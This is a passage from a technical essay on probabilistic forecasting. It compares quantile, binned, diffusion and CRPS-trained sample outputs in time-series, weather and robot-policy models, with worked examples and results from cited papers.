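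Most people see quantile outputs as a chart, usually one that draws the median as a line and shades the area between a low and a high quantile, such as 10% and 90%. This is often called a fan chart. When drivers split evenly between the two sides, the shading runs from -1.08 to +1.08, with the obstacle in the centre. The band is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of drivers pass inside it, but about two thirds of its width is practically empty. Two intervals of width 0.26, one around each peak, would also contain 80% of the drivers.

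A longer version of the *Chronos-2* report (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) notes that quantile regression can represent complex and multi-peaked shapes. It can if there are enough quantile levels, but the paper's charts show the 10% to 90% band. One chart forecasts sales at a shop that closes for a long period. When the model is given only past sales, nothing in its input shows why they are zero, and its band is wide. A record of the days the shop is open supplies this hidden variable, and the model then keeps the band narrow during the closure and forecasts the reopening. Without the record, a band from zero to normal sales looks the same whether every value in between is plausible or only the two ends are.

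Some programs also need a full distribution, and *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends filling in the values between quantiles with straight lines or smooth curves. Straight lines between nine quantile levels, with the median at 0, put 11% of cars within 0.5 of the obstacle. With Chronos-2's 21 levels, the figure is 6%. *Foundation Model Forecasts* also warns that a model trained on levels from 10% to 90% gives unreliable estimates of the 1% or 99% quantile.

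The pinball loss also only weakly penalizes errors in the quantiles near the gap. If a model moves its 40% quantile from -0.92 to 0, where the obstacle is, the expected loss at that level rises only from 0.41 to 0.50.

### Crossing quantiles

A network predicts quantiles as separate numbers, and the loss doesn't force them to be in order. Its 40% quantile can therefore end up above its 50% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of forecasting models from the software-monitoring company Datadog, sorts the predicted values before using them.

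Sorting the predicted quantiles never increases the total loss. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 for the 40% quantile and 0.1 for the 50% quantile. Swapping them lowers the sum of the two pinball losses by (0.5 - 0.4) × (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.02, whatever the outcome.

A network can also be designed so that its quantiles never cross. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) turns a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, into a forecaster that gives a probability to each of 1,024 ordered bins. Adding up these probabilities from left to right gives a curve that never falls. The quantiles are the points where this curve reaches 10%, 20% and so on, so they cannot cross. Training still uses the pinball loss on nine levels.

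### Why quantiles at each step do not make a path

Suppose a machine's temperature follows a daily wave of height 1, and the model doesn't know which of two timers controls it. Depending on the timer, the crest comes at 6:00 or 18:00, with equal probability, and the trough comes twelve hours later.

The temperature is +1 or -1 at 6:00, always 0 at noon, and +1 or -1 again at 18:00. Every quantile above the median is therefore +1 at 6:00, 0 at noon and +1 at 18:00. Joined together, these values form a line with two crests and no trough. The quantiles below the median form a line with two troughs and no crest, and the median line can lie anywhere in between. The temperature never follows any of these lines. Someone who treats the upper line as a "high scenario" would expect a daily average of 0.64, but the true average is 0 every day.

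The forecast is correct at each hour but does not show which values belong to the same future. Statisticians call the distribution at one step a marginal distribution and the distribution of the whole path a joint distribution. *Foundation Model Forecasts* points out that the marginals do not determine the joint distribution, and the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds that the same is true across different series, such as inflation and interest rates.

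Drawing a value separately for each hour does not solve this. With 24 hourly values, two of which are always 0, the chance of drawing one of the two real waves is about one in two million. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that separate draws give jagged, unrealistic paths, and proposes linking the steps with a copula, a joint distribution over ranks. A copula can make a value near the top of its range at one hour usually go with a value near the top at the next. A program draws a linked set of ranks and looks up the value at each rank in that hour's forecast, which needs only one run of the network. For the machine, the copula would have to link high ranks in the morning to low ranks in the evening. A copula that linked only neighbouring hours would probably produce days with two crests.

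Many decisions don't need the joint distribution across time steps. *PathFM* (2026) defends scores for single steps, arguing that they directly support inventory planning, resource allocation and risk management. But forecasting the total over a day, or how long a hot spell lasts, requires whole paths.

### Bins and classification

With bins, predicting a number becomes a classification problem. The network outputs one raw number per bin, and a softmax converts these into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the bin that contains the outcome and is therefore a strictly proper score.

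For the car, with bins of width 0.1, the six bins around each peak get about 1%, 7%, 17%, 17%, 7% and 1% of the probability, and the bins near the obstacle get almost none, so the output shows both peaks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models* (2026), on models of magnetic recordings from the brain, gives two reasons for using bins: they don't fix the distribution's shape in advance, and cross-entropy trains more stably than squared error.

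The bin width affects which peaks the output shows. With two bins, from -2 to 0 and from 0 to +2, each gets 50%, and a user who spreads that probability evenly over each bin would expect 25% of cars within 0.5 of the obstacle. Very narrow bins contain few examples each. With 1,000 similar passes and bins of width 0.002, even the fullest bins hold about four drivers, give or take two, so chance creates many false peaks. The most probable bin can also change with the width, just as the best prediction under the zero-one loss changes with the tolerance.

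Developers also have to decide where to put the bins. Evenly spaced bins have the same width across the whole range. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025) considers this spacing robust when data sets differ, and also tests bins spaced according to a normal distribution. The MEG paper favours bins that each contain about the same number of training values, so that every bin appears about equally often in training. These bins are wide where data are rare, so two rare peaks could fall into the same bin.

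### The order of the bins

Cross-entropy does not depend on which bins are neighbours. Suppose there are three bins, left, middle and right, and the outcome is on the right. One forecast puts 90% on the middle and 10% on the right, and another puts 90% on the left and 10% on the right. Both have a cross-entropy of 2.30, although the first puts most of its probability closer to the outcome.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MSE*, use ordinal cross-entropy instead. For each border between two bins, the loss treats "is the outcome below this border?" as a yes-or-no event, and it adds up the cross-entropies of these events:

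L = -Σ_k [P(Y ≤ k) log Q(Y ≤ k) + P(Y > k) log Q(Y > k)]

P is the true probability and Q the predicted one. The first forecast is wrong about one border and scores 2.30, and the second is wrong about both and scores 4.61. Like CRPS, the loss compares cumulative distributions, but it uses logarithms instead of squares. On average it is still lowest for the true distribution, so a model trained with it can predict two peaks.

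Ordinal cross-entropy does change which wrong forecasts score better. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the true probabilities of three ordered bins are 20%, 10% and 70%. Forecast A gives them 60%, 20% and 20%, and forecast B gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. A has a slightly lower cross-entropy (0.604 against 0.624), but B has a much lower ordinal cross-entropy (1.720 against 2.029). Wang and colleagues count this in favour of the ordinal loss. But B puts half of its probability in the middle bin, which is the least likely, so in driving the ordinal loss would favour the more dangerous forecast.

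### Classification in place of regression

Some researchers use bins for a different purpose, to train better predictors of the mean. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation. Developers usually train it with squared error, against targets that depend partly on the network's own earlier estimates. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy over bins and reported better performance, especially with large networks, on Atari games, chess, robot manipulation and Wordle. They attributed the benefit mainly to better handling of noisy targets that change during training. The gain has little to do with representing several peaks, because a value function is an average by definition and the network still outputs the mean of its binned distribution.

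Wang and colleagues' forecasting method, OCE-TS, is similar. It places a narrow bell curve on each recorded value and uses the area under the curve in each bin as the target, so neighbouring bins also get some of the probability. The network is a simple linear model, DLinear, with a softmax over 100 bins. The final forecast is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 0 for the car.

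OCE-TS had the lowest MSE on 23 of 28 forecasting tasks, covering electricity transformers, exchange rates, illness and weather. For weather 96 steps ahead, its MSE was 0.107, compared with 0.176 for ordinary DLinear and 0.143 for the best competitor. It was worse than DLinear at the longest horizon on two of the four transformer data sets. The ability to represent several peaks can't explain the lower MSE, because DLinear already aims for the conditional mean. The cause may be the way OCE-TS rescales each window of data. The experiments measured only MSE and mean absolute error, so they don't show whether the predicted distributions were right. Changing the number of bins between 30 and 100 made little difference on the two data sets tested.

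Wang and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy is less sensitive to outliers. The idea is sound, because an example's gradient with respect to each logit is at most 1 in size, while its gradient under squared error grows with the distance between prediction and target. But their theorem does not quite prove it. The theorem assumes that a certain matrix of softmax probabilities has no zero eigenvalue, and this matrix always has one because the probabilities add up to 1.

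The interPDN model in *Time Series Forecasting via Direct Per-Step Probability Distribution Modeling* (Kong and Hong, 2026) also outputs a distribution over bins at each step and takes its mean. It uses two sets of bins. The centres of one set are halfway between those of the other, so a value near a border in one set is near a centre in the other. Other branches forecast a coarser version of the series, and extra loss terms keep the branches consistent.

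The main loss is the absolute error of the mean, weighted towards nearer time steps, so it does not reward a correct distribution. For the car, a network that puts all its probability on the obstacle has the same loss as one that puts half on each side, because both have a mean of 0. The predicted probabilities therefore need not match the real distribution of outcomes, unless something else in the training shapes them.

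interPDN had the lowest MSE in 32 of 45 comparisons and the lowest mean absolute error in 38, though nine of the 45 are averages of the others. Its MSE was 2.4% lower than that of xPatch, a model with a similar core. Kong and Hong also tested the binned output by itself, without the extra branches. These are the MSEs on four transformer data sets, averaged over four horizons:

| Data set | Single number | Bins, one branch | Full interPDN |
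|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.395 | 0.385 | 0.378 |
| ETTh2 | 0.301 | 0.297 | 0.293 |
| ETTm1 | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.337 |
| ETTm2 | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.239 |

Bins alone improved results on two data sets and worsened them on two, and Kong and Hong call the improvement limited. Most of the consistent gain comes from the extra branches and the losses that link them.

### What large forecasting models output

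A model with binned outputs can produce whole paths by generating them one step at a time. It draws a bin for the first step, appends that value to its input, and predicts the next step. For the machine with two timers, the first non-zero temperature is positive or negative with equal probability, and every later value follows from it, so only the two real waves appear. Listing every possible path instead would be impractical, because 100 bins at each of ten steps give 10²⁰ combinations.

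The original Chronos model from 2024 worked this way. Each path takes many runs of the network, and early errors carry over into later steps. The successors to Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, predict quantiles for many steps in a single run, up to 1,024 steps for Chronos-2. They are much faster, but their output no longer shows how the values at different steps are related.

Toto changed in a similar way. Version 1.0 predicted a mixture of Student's t curves, which have heavier tails than bell curves, and version 2.0 predicts nine quantiles. Khwaja and colleagues report that the mixture became numerically unstable as they built larger models, and diverged when predictions approached zero, because of the variance term in its formula. The gradient of the pinball loss doesn't grow with the error, so the team also switched optimisers, from AdamW to NorMuon, which they consider better suited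 to such gradients.

Khwaja and colleagues call quantile outputs standard among leading models and give stability and calibration as the reasons. Ansari and colleagues add that quantiles need no assumption about the distribution's shape, and that the extreme levels cover rare events better. Newer models mostly use quantiles too, as in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) and *Chronicle* (2026), a model for both text and time series. *Baguan-TS* (2026) instead uses 5,000 equal bins at each step.

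| Model | Output |
|---|---|
| Chronos (2024) | Bins, drawn one step at a time |
| Chronos-2 | 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99% |
| Toto 1.0 | Mixture of Student's t curves |
| Toto 2.0 | 9 quantiles, from 10% to 90% |
| Moirai 1.0 (Salesforce) | Mixture of several kinds of curve |
| Moirai 2.0 | Quantiles |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | Quantiles |
| Chronicle | 21 quantiles, from 5% to 95% |
| Baguan-TS | 5,000 bins |

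Calibration is a weak reason to prefer quantiles to a mixture. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared quantile outputs with single curves and several mixtures, and every type except the single bell curve had a similarly low calibration error. Stable training is a stronger reason, given the problems with training mixture networks described earlier.

Toto 2.0 can also forecast long horizons in blocks, adding each block's predicted medians to its input as if they had happened. A median between two peaks could then cause further errors. For the machine with two timers, the median might be a flat line at 0, so the next block would continue from a day that never occurs. Khwaja and colleagues tested this mode on sums of regular waves, where the past determines the future, so the problem would not have appeared.

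The standard benchmarks would not reveal it either, because they score each time step separately, with CRPS, the pinball loss or the absolute error.

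## How do models that draw samples avoid the average?

A sample-based model produces a different complete future for each draw of random noise, whereas quantiles at each time step do not show which values belong to the same future.

The best-known models that draw samples use diffusion or flow matching, both of which train a network with squared error. The network still predicts an average, but it receives a noisy copy of the outcome along with the input, so it averages only over outcomes compatible with both. The less noise the copy contains, the fewer such outcomes there are.

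### Squared error on a noisy outcome

Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, set out the usual training procedure. For each example:

1. The program takes the recorded outcome a, draws a random number z from a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and picks a time t between 0 and 1.
2. It mixes the two into x_t = (1 - t)z + ta, which is pure noise at t = 0 and the outcome itself at t = 1.
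3. The network receives x_t, t and the original input, such as the camera image, and predicts a - z. The loss is the squared error of this prediction.

(The symbol x_t is standard, but it stands for a noisy outcome and not for the input x.)

The difference a - z is the velocity, the direction that leads from the noise to the outcome. It equals (a - x_t)/(1 - t), so the best prediction under squared error is

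v(x_t, t) = (E[a|x_t] - x_t)/(1 - t)

If a network predicts the velocity correctly, we can therefore also calculate the average outcome given the noisy copy. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) gives the same identity solved for that average, as E[a|x_t] = x_t + (1 - t)v.

To draw a sample, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 0, moves a short distance along the predicted velocity, and runs the network again from the new position. It repeats this until t = 1.

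Diffusion models work in much the same way. Their networks learn to remove noise from an outcome, and most samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. Fiquet and Simoncelli (2024), in *Video Prediction Using Score-Based Conditional Density Estimation*, explain the link to probability with an identity from the 1950s and 1960s. If y is an outcome plus noise of standard deviation σ, then

E[outcome | y] = y + σ² × (slope of the log density at y)

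The step from the noisy copy to the average outcome therefore points towards more probable values. A network trained only with squared error provides the direction a sampler needs.

### The two-point example

Suppose drivers pass the obstacle at exactly -1 or +1, with equal probability. At time t, the noisy copies form two bell curves of width 1 - t, centred at -t and +t. The odds that a copy at x_t came from +1 rather than -1 are exp(2t·x_t/(1 - t)²), which makes the best guess

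E[a|x_t] = tanh(t·x_t/(1 - t)²)

The function tanh is S-shaped. It is 0 at 0 and approaches -1 and +1 on either side.

At t = 0 the best guess is 0 whatever the noise is, because pure noise contains no information about the driver. This table follows one sample that starts at 0.5 and takes ten equal steps.

| Time t | Position x_t | Best guess of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
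| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sample first drifts towards the centre because the guess is close to the average. Near the centre, this drift reverses at about t = 0.38, where t/(1 - t)² reaches 1. After that, when the sample is slightly to the right of the centre, the guess is further right, so the sample moves right. A sample that starts at -0.5 follows the mirror image of this path and ends at -1, so half of all draws end on each side.

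Going from t = 0 to t = 1 in a single step gives the average, because it takes the sample from z to z + (0 - z) = 0, where the obstacle is. The last step always lands on the current best guess, so that step has to start late, when the guess is clearly on one side. With equal steps and the exact formula, the share of samples that end within 0.5 of the obstacle is 100% for one step, 42% for two, 4% for four and about 0.01% for ten.

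Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed a diffusion model on the same two points. Here too, the centre is stable at first and becomes unstable at a critical time. Their sampler adds fresh noise throughout, so the starting noise has little influence. Movements before the critical time die out, and the noise around that time determines which point the sample moves towards.

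This suggests that a sampler can skip the earliest steps. They tested the idea by starting partway through, with a sample from a bell curve matched to that stage. They measured the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, with ten sampling steps, the late start improved a standard sampler's FID from 43.35 to 28.77.

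### What the exact solution would do

Bertrand and colleagues point out that a model that minimised the flow-matching loss exactly could only reproduce its training data. With a finite training set, the best velocity is a weighted average of the directions towards the training examples, and near t = 1 almost all the weight is on the closest one. On CIFAR-10, a single image already dominates before t = 0.2.

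Real models produce new images because their networks do not fit the exact velocity. Bertrand and colleagues tested when during sampling this matters by following the exact velocity up to a chosen time and the trained network after that. Switching at 0.2 or earlier gave images as new as those from the network alone. Switching at 0.4 or later gave almost the same image as following the exact velocity throughout.

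The same problem is worse in forecasting, because each recorded input usually has only one outcome. A network that fitted such data exactly would return that outcome at every draw, so a model still has to combine information from similar inputs to produce the second peak.

### Two discs that meet

Fiquet and Simoncelli tested sampling on videos in which two discs move across a blank background and one may cover the other. In the training videos, the larger disc was always in front. Their network received two past frames and a noisy version of the next one, and learned to remove noise of any strength.

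They then gave it two discs of equal size on a collision course, with pure noise in place of the next frame. One run of the network produced a blurry mixture of the two possible outcomes, in which one disc or the other is in front. Sampling in many small steps produced sharp frames, with each disc in front about half the time. As they made one disc larger, it appeared in front more often, and when the difference in size was clear, it was in front in almost all the samples.

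The contrast grew when they fed each predicted frame back in to predict the next. The single-run predictions became an uninformative blur after a few frames, while the sampled ones remained a coherent video of moving discs. But a disc that reappeared after being fully covered often had a different size, colour or position, because the network kept only two frames in memory.

On natural videos, the same kind of network at very high noise levels matched one trained to predict the next frame. At the start of sampling, a diffusion model is an ordinary squared-error forecaster, and the later steps move its output away from the average.

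### Training the samples directly

A second approach needs only one run of the network per sample. The network receives random numbers along with its input, and developers train it with a proper score computed from a few of its own outputs. Most use the CRPS, often with only two draws. If these are X₁ and X₂, and y is the recorded outcome, the loss is

L = ½(|X₁ - y| + |X₂ - y|) - ½|X₁ - X₂|

The first part is the average error of the draws, and the second lowers the loss as the draws move apart. In the two-point example, suppose the network turns its noise into -s or +s with equal probability. The average distance between two draws is then s. For s up to 1, the average error is 1, so the expected loss is 1 - s/2. Above 1, the average error is s, so the expected loss is s/2. The loss is lowest, at 0.5, when s = 1, which puts the draws where the drivers are.

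Without the second part, every s from 0 to 1 would have the same loss, so nothing would push the draws away from 0. With it, training separates the draws of even a nearly collapsed network. If both draws are close to 0 and the driver passes at +1, the two parts of the loss push the lower draw equally in opposite directions, but both push the upper draw to the right, so only the upper draw moves. If the driver passes at -1, only the lower draw moves, to the left.

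*Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) varied the weight of this second part on Lorenz '96, a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere. Larger weights kept the draws from collapsing together and reduced overfitting.

### What the "fair" version corrects

The textbook formula for the CRPS of a set of draws rewards spread by averaging the distance between draws over all pairs, including each draw paired with itself. These self-pairs always have a distance of zero. With two draws, they make up half the pairs, so the reward for spread is half as large as it should be.

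This changes what the network learns. If 70% of drivers pass on the right, a network trained with two draws and the textbook formula scores best by going right 90% of the time. If the outcomes form a bell curve, it scores best with a spread 38% as wide as the true one. With 50 draws that figure rises to 96%, but training on 50 draws at once takes much more computation. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a report on a weather model, instead uses the fair version of the formula, which leaves out the self-pairs.

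*DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026) explains a weakness of the fair version using the case of two draws. If one draw is above the outcome and the other below, the loss is exactly zero, however far away they are. For an outcome of 0, draws of -100 and +100 get the same loss as two perfect draws. If both draws are on the same side of the outcome, training corrects only the nearer one.

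Averaged over many independent draws, the fair score still favours the true distribution, because a network that spreads its draws too widely often puts both draws on the same side of the outcome. But a single training step gives the network little guidance. Espinosa and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" score, which is 95% fair and 5% textbook. In the 70/30 example, this raises the best share for the right side only from 70% to 70.5%.

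### Ensembles of weather forecasts

Weather researchers have tested both approaches at scale. GenCast, a diffusion model, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time, according to *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026). AIFS-CRPS, also from ECMWF, and FGN take the second approach and add noise through the layers that rescale the network's internal values.

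Cheon's own model, Sonny-ENS, gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at every forecast step. Three networks produce 17 forecasts each. Cheon first trained them with ordinary squared-error methods, then with the fair CRPS on two draws, and finally with the CRPS on forecasts of one to three days. These are the training costs that Cheon reports, on different chips:

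| Model | How it draws samples | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Diffusion | 160 TPU-days |
| FGN | Noise input, trained with a proper score | 490 TPU-days |
| AIFS-CRPS | Noise input, trained with CRPS | 896 GPU-days |
| Sonny-ENS | Dropout, trained with CRPS | 2.7 GPU-days |

For 2022, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than ENS on 96% of 570 combinations, and its CRPS over the main variables was 8.3% lower on average. Sonny-ENS was 2.2% ahead of the operational version of GenCast but 6.3% behind FGN. For 2020, a version of GenCast that started from ERA5 was 2.8% ahead of Sonny-ENS.

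Some of the advantage over ENS comes from the starting data, because Sonny-ENS started from ERA5 and ENS from the analysis available at the time. When Cheon also started Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis, its CRPS was 9% to 14% worse on the first day but differed by less than 1.5% after day 10. The gaps between the learned models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in grid, training compute and starting data as well as in how they draw samples.

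Sonny-ENS was also well calibrated. The spread of its ensemble divided by the error of the ensemble mean averaged 0.99, and the ideal value is 1. Dropout is not targeted at places where forecasts are uncertain, and it disturbed the model mostly in the tropics. But the differences between forecasts then grew in the storm tracks of the middle latitudes, where small errors in the real atmosphere grow fastest. This growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of the instability, although no term in the loss rewards this.

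### Right at every point, wrong as a map

CRPS scores each place separately, so individual forecasts can look incoherent, with too much or too little variation at some scales, as *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) notes.

*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* describes ACE2.5, a climate model from the Allen Institute for AI that replaces squared error with a loss made up of 90% fair CRPS and 10% spectral energy score. The spectral part breaks each map into waves and applies the energy score to every wave, so this part depends on both the height of the waves and the position of their crests.

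ACE2, which was trained with squared error, kept 36% of the real energy in rainfall patterns between about 220 and 400 km long, while its successor, ACE2.5, kept 86%. ACE2.5 takes daily steps and ACE2 took six-hourly ones, but the time step does not explain the gain, because a six-hourly version of ACE2.5 kept 94%. A version of ACE2.5 trained with squared error gave smoother and less realistic rain.

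The team then trained the model with CRPS alone. Its maps had too much fine detail, visible as noise, which spread to all variables as the model ran on its own output:

| | CRPS alone | CRPS and spectral term |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ten-year mean temperature | 0.94 K | 0.20 K |
| Error in ten-year mean rainfall | 0.65 mm/day | 0.34 mm/day |
| Spread divided by error, day 5 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

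With the spectral term, the noise disappeared and the ensemble was no longer under-dispersed. Despite good calibration over days, ACE2.5 underestimates how much the global mean temperature varies from year to year.

Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared such losses more systematically in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. They trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS on a grid of about 1°. One used the almost fair CRPS, one an energy score over the whole globe, and one an energy score over each point and its neighbours, with a weak global term. All three had similar accuracy in 2022. In the tropics, the model trained with the neighbourhood score did somewhat better and the one trained with the global score somewhat worse.

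A second test used smaller models to compare the fine detail produced by twelve losses. Plain CRPS and the global energy score both controlled the small scales poorly, and the energy score had no advantage even though it is computed over the whole map at once. This agrees with the electricity example, where the energy score only weakly penalised a forecast that ignored the link between the two hours. Every loss that treated the scales separately gave more realistic maps. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the type of score. Lang and colleagues caution that larger models, longer training or finer grids could change these results.

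Forecasting centres have already adopted the idea, and the operational version of the AIFS ensemble uses a loss that scores several scales separately. Coastlines make it awkward to split ocean fields into waves, so Espinosa and colleagues instead apply the energy score to overlapping squares of three by three grid cells.

### Two older kinds of sampler

Generative adversarial networks also turn noise into samples. A generator network produces the samples and trains to fool a second network, which learns to tell them from real data. If every sample for the car is a realistic pass on the right, the second network can't easily tell any single one from real data. Training pushes the generator to include the left only when the second network detects that too many samples pass on the right. The generator can then switch to the left, and the cycle can repeat. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*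 (2026) describes the result, called mode collapse, as learning to sample from a single mode instead of the whole distribution.

Variational autoencoders lose peaks in a different way. During training, an encoder receives the real outcome and passes a short code to a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the outcome. The loss penalizes information in the code, so that the decoder can later work with random codes. If the decoder assumes a bell curve of width 1, then for drivers at -1 and +1, a code that identifies the side lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.5 but adds a penalty of at least 0.69. The total loss is therefore lowest when the code carries no information, and the decoder then outputs the average, 0.

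### How often each peak comes up

Diffusion models rarely lose a whole peak, but the share of samples in each peak can be wrong. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) examined 14,500 images from a model that NVIDIA had trained on CIFAR-10. The model drew horses and cars too often, and birds and deer too rarely. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) gives examples from biology, such as models that produce the common structural elements of proteins at unnatural rates, and corrects such models with further training.

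The two-point formula shows where a model gets these shares. If a fraction w of drivers pass on the right, the best guess becomes

E[a|x_t] = tanh(t·x_t/(1 - t)² + ½ log(w/(1 - w)))

For w = 0.7, the second term is 0.42. At t = 0 it is the only term, and the guess is 0.4, the conditional mean. At t = 0.9 and x_t = 0.9, the first term is 81, so the share of drivers has almost no effect on the guess. The network can learn w only from very noisy copies, where its guess still averages the possible outcomes.

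Earlier work had suggested that diffusion models could not learn the weights of well-separated peaks, because the slope of the log density of clean data hardly depends on those weights. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove that for mixtures of bell curves the noisier stages supply the missing information, and that a small training loss then implies a small error in the weights. Diffusion models therefore don't inevitably get the weights wrong, though a poor choice of noise levels can weaken the link between loss and error and exaggerate some peaks.

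Even with a perfect sampler, the share of each outcome has to be estimated by counting draws. With 100 draws, the estimate of a 30% share falls within about 9 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time, and a peak that holds 1% of the probability gets no draws 37% of the time. *Deterministic Mode Proposals* (2026), a paper on outlining objects in images, also points out that the user has to sort the draws into groups before counting them. It proposes calculating the shares from the trained velocity instead. In the car example, once the peaks are known to be at -1 and +1, an initial guess of 0.4 means that 70% of the probability is at +1 and 30% is at -1.

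### False outcomes and computing time

Samples can also land between the peaks. In the exact solution, the best guess changes very quickly with position near the centre, with a slope of t/(1 - t)² that rises from 2 at t = 0.5 to 90 at t = 0.9. A network that produces a gentler slope leaves some samples between the peaks, which fits the false probability that Guilhoto and colleagues found between the branches of the inverse sine.

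Networks with a noise input have the same problem if their output changes smoothly with the noise, because the output has to pass through every value between -1 and +1. If the output changes by at most 10 for each unit of noise, about 4% of the samples fall within 0.5 of the obstacle. If the limit is 100, about 0.4% do. CRPS hardly penalises this, for the reasons given earlier.

The two approaches differ most in computing time. A 15-day forecast in 12-hour steps with 50 members takes 1,500 runs of a network trained with CRPS. A flow-matching model that runs its network 20 to 100 times per sample would take 30,000 to 150,000 runs. Sonny-ENS produces its 51 forecasts in 69 seconds on one GPU.

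### When the user wants one answer

Averaging many samples brings back the conditional mean, so the forecast becomes smooth again. In the two-point example, even the average of two draws lands on the obstacle half the time.

A single sample is less accurate than a squared-error forecast, as in the earlier tests. Five days ahead, one forecast from ACE2.5 had an error of 63 m in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, compared with 40 m for ACE2, which was trained with squared error. For a calibrated ensemble of M members, a single member's error should be √(2M/(M + 1)) times that of the ensemble mean, or 1.34 times for nine members. The measured ratio was within 1% of this value.

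A user can get a realistic and less arbitrary answer by choosing the draw with the smallest total distance to all the others. If 70 of 100 draws for the car are on the right, the chosen draw is one of those 70. This method works less well for whole weather maps, where any two draws differ in thousands of details.

Users who know what they will do with the forecast often don't need to choose a single sample. In July 2022, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time. Five days earlier, the average of the Sonny-ENS forecasts for England and northern France was 7.7 K above normal, and the value later recorded in ERA5 was 9.35 K. The individual forecasts ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 K above normal, so a health service could have counted how many exceeded its own danger level.

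To estimate a quantity such as peak demand, the user has to calculate it for each draw and then average the results. Averaging the draws first would give the same 70 MW peak as in the electricity example.

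## Is averaging the reason why robot policies trained by regression do worse?

Many robots learn by imitation, which roboticists call behavioural cloning. A person guides a robot arm through a task a few hundred times, and a network, called a policy, learns to predict the person's next actions from what the robot observes. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, which turn noise into an action, have a reputation for performing better than policies trained by regression.

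The usual explanation for why regression policies do worse is that they average. If some demonstrators push a block around its left side and others around its right, a regression policy predicts an action in between, while a sampling policy picks one way and follows it. Florence and colleagues used this argument in 2021 to support a network that scores candidate actions instead of outputting one, and it also motivated Chi and colleagues' Diffusion Policy in 2023. The explanation works only if the demonstrations contain conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conflicts explain the gap in performance.

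### The same networks, trained two ways

Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had given the sampling policies better networks than the regression policies. They took three network designs from diffusion policies and turned each into a regression policy by fixing its noise and time inputs at zero. The 28 benchmarks used measurements of the robot and objects, camera images, 3D point clouds or language instructions. For the language tasks, they retrained π0, a large pretrained robot model.

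On most benchmarks the two kinds of policy did about equally well. The flow policy led by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which demand high precision. These are success rates for policies that receive measurements, using the best network design and training checkpoint for each:

| Task | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block to a target) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (four subtasks in any order) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
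| Square, operators of mixed skill | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Transport, skilled operators | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Transport, operators of mixed skill | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Tool-Hang (a precise insertion task) | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Push-T and Kitchen are standard examples of tasks that people do in several ways, yet regression does nearly as well as flow on both. Operators of mixed skill presumably vary more in how they do a task, but the gap between regression and flow on Transport is only slightly larger with them (0.24 against 0.20).

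### Do the sampled actions form separate groups?

Pan and colleagues then checked whether the trained flow policy's action distribution had several peaks. They chose observations where several actions seemed equally good, such as a Push-T position from which the robot could go around either side of the block. They sampled many actions for each observation and found a single cluster every time. In Push-T, all the sampled paths went around the same side.

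They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. In the car example, this would usually steer the car into the obstacle, because the average of 64 draws would lie within 0.25 of the obstacle's centre about 95% of the time. The robots' success rates fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

Both tests examine the policy rather than the demonstrations, though, so they can miss the harm done by averaging. Suppose people do a task in two ways, and the flow policy has settled on one of them while the regression policy averages the two. The flow samples would then form one cluster and averaging them would do no harm, even though averaging is why regression does worse. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen to flow policies, which drifted towards one of two ways of picking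 up a cup when they had few demonstrations or trained for too long.

### Demonstrations that cannot conflict

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues avoids this problem. They ran a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang, always starting from zero noise, and used its actions as new training data. With the starting noise fixed, the policy has only one response to each observation, so regression has no conflicting actions to average.

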